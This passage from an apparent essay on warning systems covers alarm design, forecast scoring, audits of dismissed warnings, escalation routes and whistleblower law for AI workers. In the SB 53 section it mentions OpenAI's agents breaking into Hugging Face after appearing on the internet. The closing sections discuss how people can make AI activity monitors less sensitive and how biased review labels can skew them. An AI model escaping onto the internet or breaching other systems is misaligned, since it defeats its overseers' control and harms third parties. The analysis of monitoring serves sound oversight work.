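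Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared the effects of giving people a probability, advice, or both. In their first study, 240 American students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed price to be safe. For half of them the price was 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75 percent. When it was, students paid 88 percent of the time if they saw only the probability, 62 percent if they saw only the advice to pay, and 82 percent if they saw both. Advice alone worked slightly better when the right choice was to do nothing.

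False alarms made the students less willing to act on later warnings, but this cry-wolf effect was smaller when they had seen the probabilities. A second study found little sign that explaining how the advice was worked out could replace showing the probabilities.

Losses in this game were ten cents each and happened about half the time, so they were neither rare nor disastrous. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a more realistic task, in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Adding a probability to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did neither.

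Telling people the accurate probability of a threat can also lead them not to act. In two experiments reported in *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024), people who saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the warning area's outline. But when the outline enclosed every place with at least a 10 percent chance of a tornado, the people who saw probabilities made worse decisions where the chance was low and better ones where it was high, with no overall gain. In interviews, tornado survivors said they would not take shelter at 10 percent, though they would look for more information and tell others. This is a problem for an institution that issues warnings at 0.1 percent, because people who see that number may not act on it.

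Machines often give grades instead of numbers. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students watch an alarm in a simulated chemical plant while they did arithmetic for another task. The alarm checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students could not inspect a container themselves and had to decide from the signal alone whether to repair it. Each student had one of three systems:

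| System | Signal | Times given | Share that were true | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Weaker warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Grading the alarms reduced needless repairs but not misses. The students ignored nearly all of the 34 weaker warnings, about six of which were true. They were right to, because both kinds of error lost them two points, which puts the warning threshold at 50 percent. In a plant where a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a needless repair, ignoring such warnings would be disastrous.

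A later experiment by the same group counts against grading. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) found that people missed the fewest faults with a plain yes-or-no alarm that had a strict threshold. The alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems did, so people must have compensated, presumably by following it more often. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared graded and plain alarms in a simulated search of subway baggage. When the detector was right 90 percent of the time, people with graded advice did worse than people with plain advice, and worse than the detector alone. This is weak evidence because that group had only six people.

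Warning grades seem most useful when the institution has attached a response to each one, as American missile warning did with its levels of conference call. A duty officer who saw a weak signal had to decide only which call to hold, rather than whether the signal deserved attention.

Alerts should show reviewers the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, rather than its hit rate, the share of threats it catches. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 people look for threats in drone images with the help of an imperfect detector. Those who knew how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and when it did not scored higher than those who knew its hit rate.

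### Scoring a record of forecasts

Once people state probabilities, a manager can judge them on a series of warnings instead of the latest one. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

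Suppose an engineer gives twenty warnings, each with a 5 percent chance of failure, and one comes true. The nineteen false alarms each add 0.05², or 0.0025, and the real failure adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total is 0.95, and the average is 0.0475. Other people who faced the same twenty cases might have scored as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.95 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
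| 0% every time | 0.05 |
| 5% every time | 0.0475 |
| 50% for the real failure and one other case, 0% for the rest | 0.025 |

Counting right and wrong answers gives a very different ranking. The person who dismissed all twenty warnings was right 95 percent of the time, while an engineer who asked for an inspection each time found a problem only once. In a well-known thought experiment, a security guard works in a building that hardly anyone tries to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking and assumes there is no threat. He is now right 99.9 percent of the time, but he adds nothing to the building's safety.

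The Brier score rewards honesty. If the real chance is p and someone states f, the average score in the long run is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part. The second is zero only when f equals p, so nobody can expect to do better by exaggerating or downplaying a danger.

Honest forecasts improve a Brier score very little when threats are rare. Saying 0 percent when the real chance is 5 percent worsens the average score by 0.0025. If the real chance is 0.1 percent, the difference is one millionth. There is a 36 percent chance that none of the engineer's twenty warnings comes true, in which case the person who dismissed them all gets a perfect score. A manager who ranked staff by Brier score would see almost no difference between the guard and colleagues.

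One remedy is to penalize errors in proportion to the harm they cause. With a penalty of 1 point for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, the engineer loses 19 points over the twenty cases and the person who dismissed everything loses 1,000. But this difference appears only after a disaster, and until then dismissing everything earns the best score under any reasonable scoring system.

Institutions could instead ask for forecasts of things that happen more often. Before Challenger, an engineer could have forecast whether the next flight would come back with soot behind a seal. Checking that forecast would have tested the engineer's understanding of the joint without waiting for an accident. But someone can predict soot well and still be wrong about how much of it the joint can survive.

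Scoring works better for software, which can make thousands of forecasts quickly. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tests a program that uses a wearable sensor to detect when someone is getting out of bed. About 2 percent of the 7,978 short recordings contained a bed exit, so a program that always answered no would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Forecasting the average rate every time would have given a Brier score of 0.0207, while the tested program scored 0.0021, about a tenth of that.

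### Re-examining dismissed warnings

An institution that dismisses a warning often never learns whether it was true. It can find out by taking a random sample of dismissed warnings and investigating them properly. If a share s of them are real threats, a sample of n will contain at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of finding one, n has to be about 3 divided by s:

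| Real threats among the dismissed warnings | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Reviewing the last sample at ten minutes per warning would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. If reviewers recognise only half of the real threats on the second look, the sample has to be twice as large. Finding no real threats in a small sample of 300 dismissed warnings is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are real, but it hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

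Investigators can do much better if they look mainly where misses are likely. Suppose an institution has dismissed a million warnings, of which 100 were real, and 80 of those were among the 50,000 that came closest to the threshold. A random sample of about 1,900 from that group would have a 95 percent chance of containing a real threat. The institution should still check some of the other dismissed warnings, because their scores may be wrong. OpenAI's practice of sending a random 5 percent of unflagged agent activity to a second reviewer serves this purpose.

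Another method, used at airports, is to insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Supervisors know where these weapons are, so they can measure the screeners' hit rate without waiting for a real attack. But the pictures resemble threats that somebody has already thought of, so the hit rate may not hold for new kinds of threat.

Most organisations receive few enough written warnings from their staff, perhaps a few dozen a year, to reread all of them. The reader can judge whether dismissing a warning was reasonable on the evidence without knowing whether a disaster followed. This also gives managers some reason to be careful, since a bad dismissal may come to light even if nothing goes wrong. The main drawback, where the warnings are about people, is the loss of privacy. For example, re-examining the ChatGPT accounts that reviewers decided not to refer to the police would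 mean reading those conversations again.

### A route past a superior who has refused

True warnings are less likely to be lost when any one of several reviewers can pass them on than when all of them must, so many institutions let staff take a rejected warning to somebody else. This second route helps only if people use it. Suppose a superior passes on 60 percent of true warnings. If a quarter of the people whose warnings are rejected try the second route, and the second reviewer accepts half of those warnings, the share that gets through rises only to 65 percent.

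Many people will hesitate to go over a superior's head, as Rodney Rocha hesitated over his e-mail about Columbia. Doing so is often more dangerous than giving the original warning, so people privately set a higher threshold for it.

An institution can avoid this by having the superior forward every rejected warning with a reason, so that the employee does not have to defy anyone. In the example, 80 percent of true warnings would then get through. The share of false warnings that get through would also rise, from 10 to 19 percent if both people accept 10 percent of the false warnings they review. The second person has to look at the evidence, because calling the superior and accepting the answer adds no further check.

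A nurse who is worried about a patient usually calls a junior doctor, who may or may not call a senior one. Some hospitals add a second route by letting the nurse summon an emergency team directly. Hillman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams or carry on as before. Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care did not clearly differ. Staff often failed to call the team even for patients who met the written criteria. A second route can produce many more warnings, but the trial does not show that it saves lives.

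### Punishing bad faith and not honest error

If an institution punishes only people who knew their warning was false or didn't care whether it was, an honest person's f, the personal loss from a false alarm, should fall almost to zero, though not all the way, because investigators make mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 10 and investigators wrongly find bad faith in 2 percent of honest false alarms. The expected penalty is then 0.2, and if m + r is 10, the private threshold falls from 50 to about 2 percent. If colleagues' disapproval, which no rule can forbid, adds another 1 to f, the threshold rises to 11 percent.

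Whistleblower law makes the same distinction through the standard of reasonable belief. American courts generally ask whether the employee really believed the report, and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information would have believed it too. An employee who meets both tests is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong. In principle this removes outcome bias, because the court has to judge the belief by what the employee knew at the time.

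An engineer who sees a 1 in 500 chance that a dam will fail has a reasonable belief about the odds. It is less clear whether those odds amount to "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", the wording in the federal law that protects government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), an appeals court weighed how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A small chance of a great many deaths might therefore qualify, much as it would under the warning-threshold formula, although timing counts against dangers that are years away.

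A serious weakness of belief-based protection is that a poor performer who expects to lose a job can make a false report first and claim protection. *Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory game. Protection that was easy to obtain produced more true reports and more fraudulent ones. The players acting as prosecutors became less inclined to investigate, which weakened the deterrent, as in Takáts's model of bank reports. These effects were milder when protection required evidence. But requiring evidence also excludes the honest employee who has only a doubtful reading, so the rule is better suited to reports of fraud than to warnings of rare disasters.

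### The law for AI workers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this leaves out many AI workers, because the risks they worry about are often still legal. One of their examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and would not promise never to criticise the company. He stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares for refusing, whether or not his criticism was right. OpenAI gave way after press coverage.

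California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further than most laws. It forbids developers of the largest AI models to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The bigger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report the disclosures to their officers and directors every quarter. This gives employees a second route that does not depend on their boss. Quarterly reports could be too slow, though, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after staff first noticed them on the internet.

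The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem has to rely on older laws. And a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the attorney general would probably not have qualified.

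SB 53 does make retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Proof is often the main obstacle to a retaliation claim. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who suspect retaliation may keep quiet either way.

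There is no equivalent federal law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect contractors and current and former employees who report what they "reasonably believe" to be a violation or a security weakness. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says a violation would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for AI safety rules but says their timing is uncertain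 under a divided government.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the safety laws for advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of the bill's authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it passes, Congress will have to make sure that California's employees don't lose their protection.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. It also requires member states to penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods. The directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law, which since August 2026 have included breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach that an employee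 can report.

### Paying whistleblowers

None of these measures pays people for warnings, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. In the formula for the private threshold, a large reward lowers the threshold, as a small penalty for false alarms does. If f is 10 and m + r is 10, adding 990 to r lowers the threshold from 50 to 1 percent.

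*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of large American frauds, found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where they can claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent in industries without that opportunity. The study found no sign that the money had led to more frivolous lawsuits, which eases the obvious fear that payment will attract false reports.

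The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, but more than 14,000 of them came from two people. This nuisance is manageable because an agency can deal with one person's tips together. Since 2020, the SEC has also been able to bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards. Because it pays only after a successful case, an invented story is unlikely to earn anything.

That same condition makes rewards a poor fit for rare disasters. A fraud leaves documents that can prove the whistleblower right, but the engineer with the 1 in 500 chance would go unpaid 499 times out of 500 if payment depended on the dam failing. An institution could instead pay for a well-documented warning, whatever happened next, but someone would have to judge the quality of each one, and people would have a reason to file many of them.

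### Applying the rules to automated monitors

An automated monitor can't be fired, so it doesn't need protection from retaliation. The other rules are easy to apply to it because it already produces scores and its operators can check thousands of its decisions. But the people who choose its settings have deadlines and careers, and they can make it less sensitive.

The bed-exit program shows how tempting this can be. With the alarm threshold at 20 percent, it caught 94.1 percent of bed exits and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. At 70 percent, it caught 87.0 percent and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. Whoever raised the threshold would get credit for removing more than four fifths of the false alarms. The share of missed bed exits would more than double, but staff on a real ward might not notice until a patient fell.

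Some changes to alarm settings are sensible, so it would be a mistake to forbid them all. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compares 15 care providers who used a patient monitor's default settings with 15 whose alarm thresholds were adapted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. A company could allow changes but record each one, have somebody outside the affected project approve it, and first run the new setting on old incidents and planted tests to see what it would miss. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable hospital monitors, recommends that anyone who reports an alarm's precision also give the number of alerts used to calculate it and explain how they decided which were true.

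That last detail matters even more if a company uses its staff's decisions to retrain a monitor. Reviewers who are afraid of delaying a project may mark doubtful flags as false alarms. A monitor trained on those labels will give similar activity a lower score, so the reviewers' fear will affect cases they have never seen. The company could reduce this risk by getting labels from people who have no stake in the project, or by rechecking a sample of the dismissed flags.
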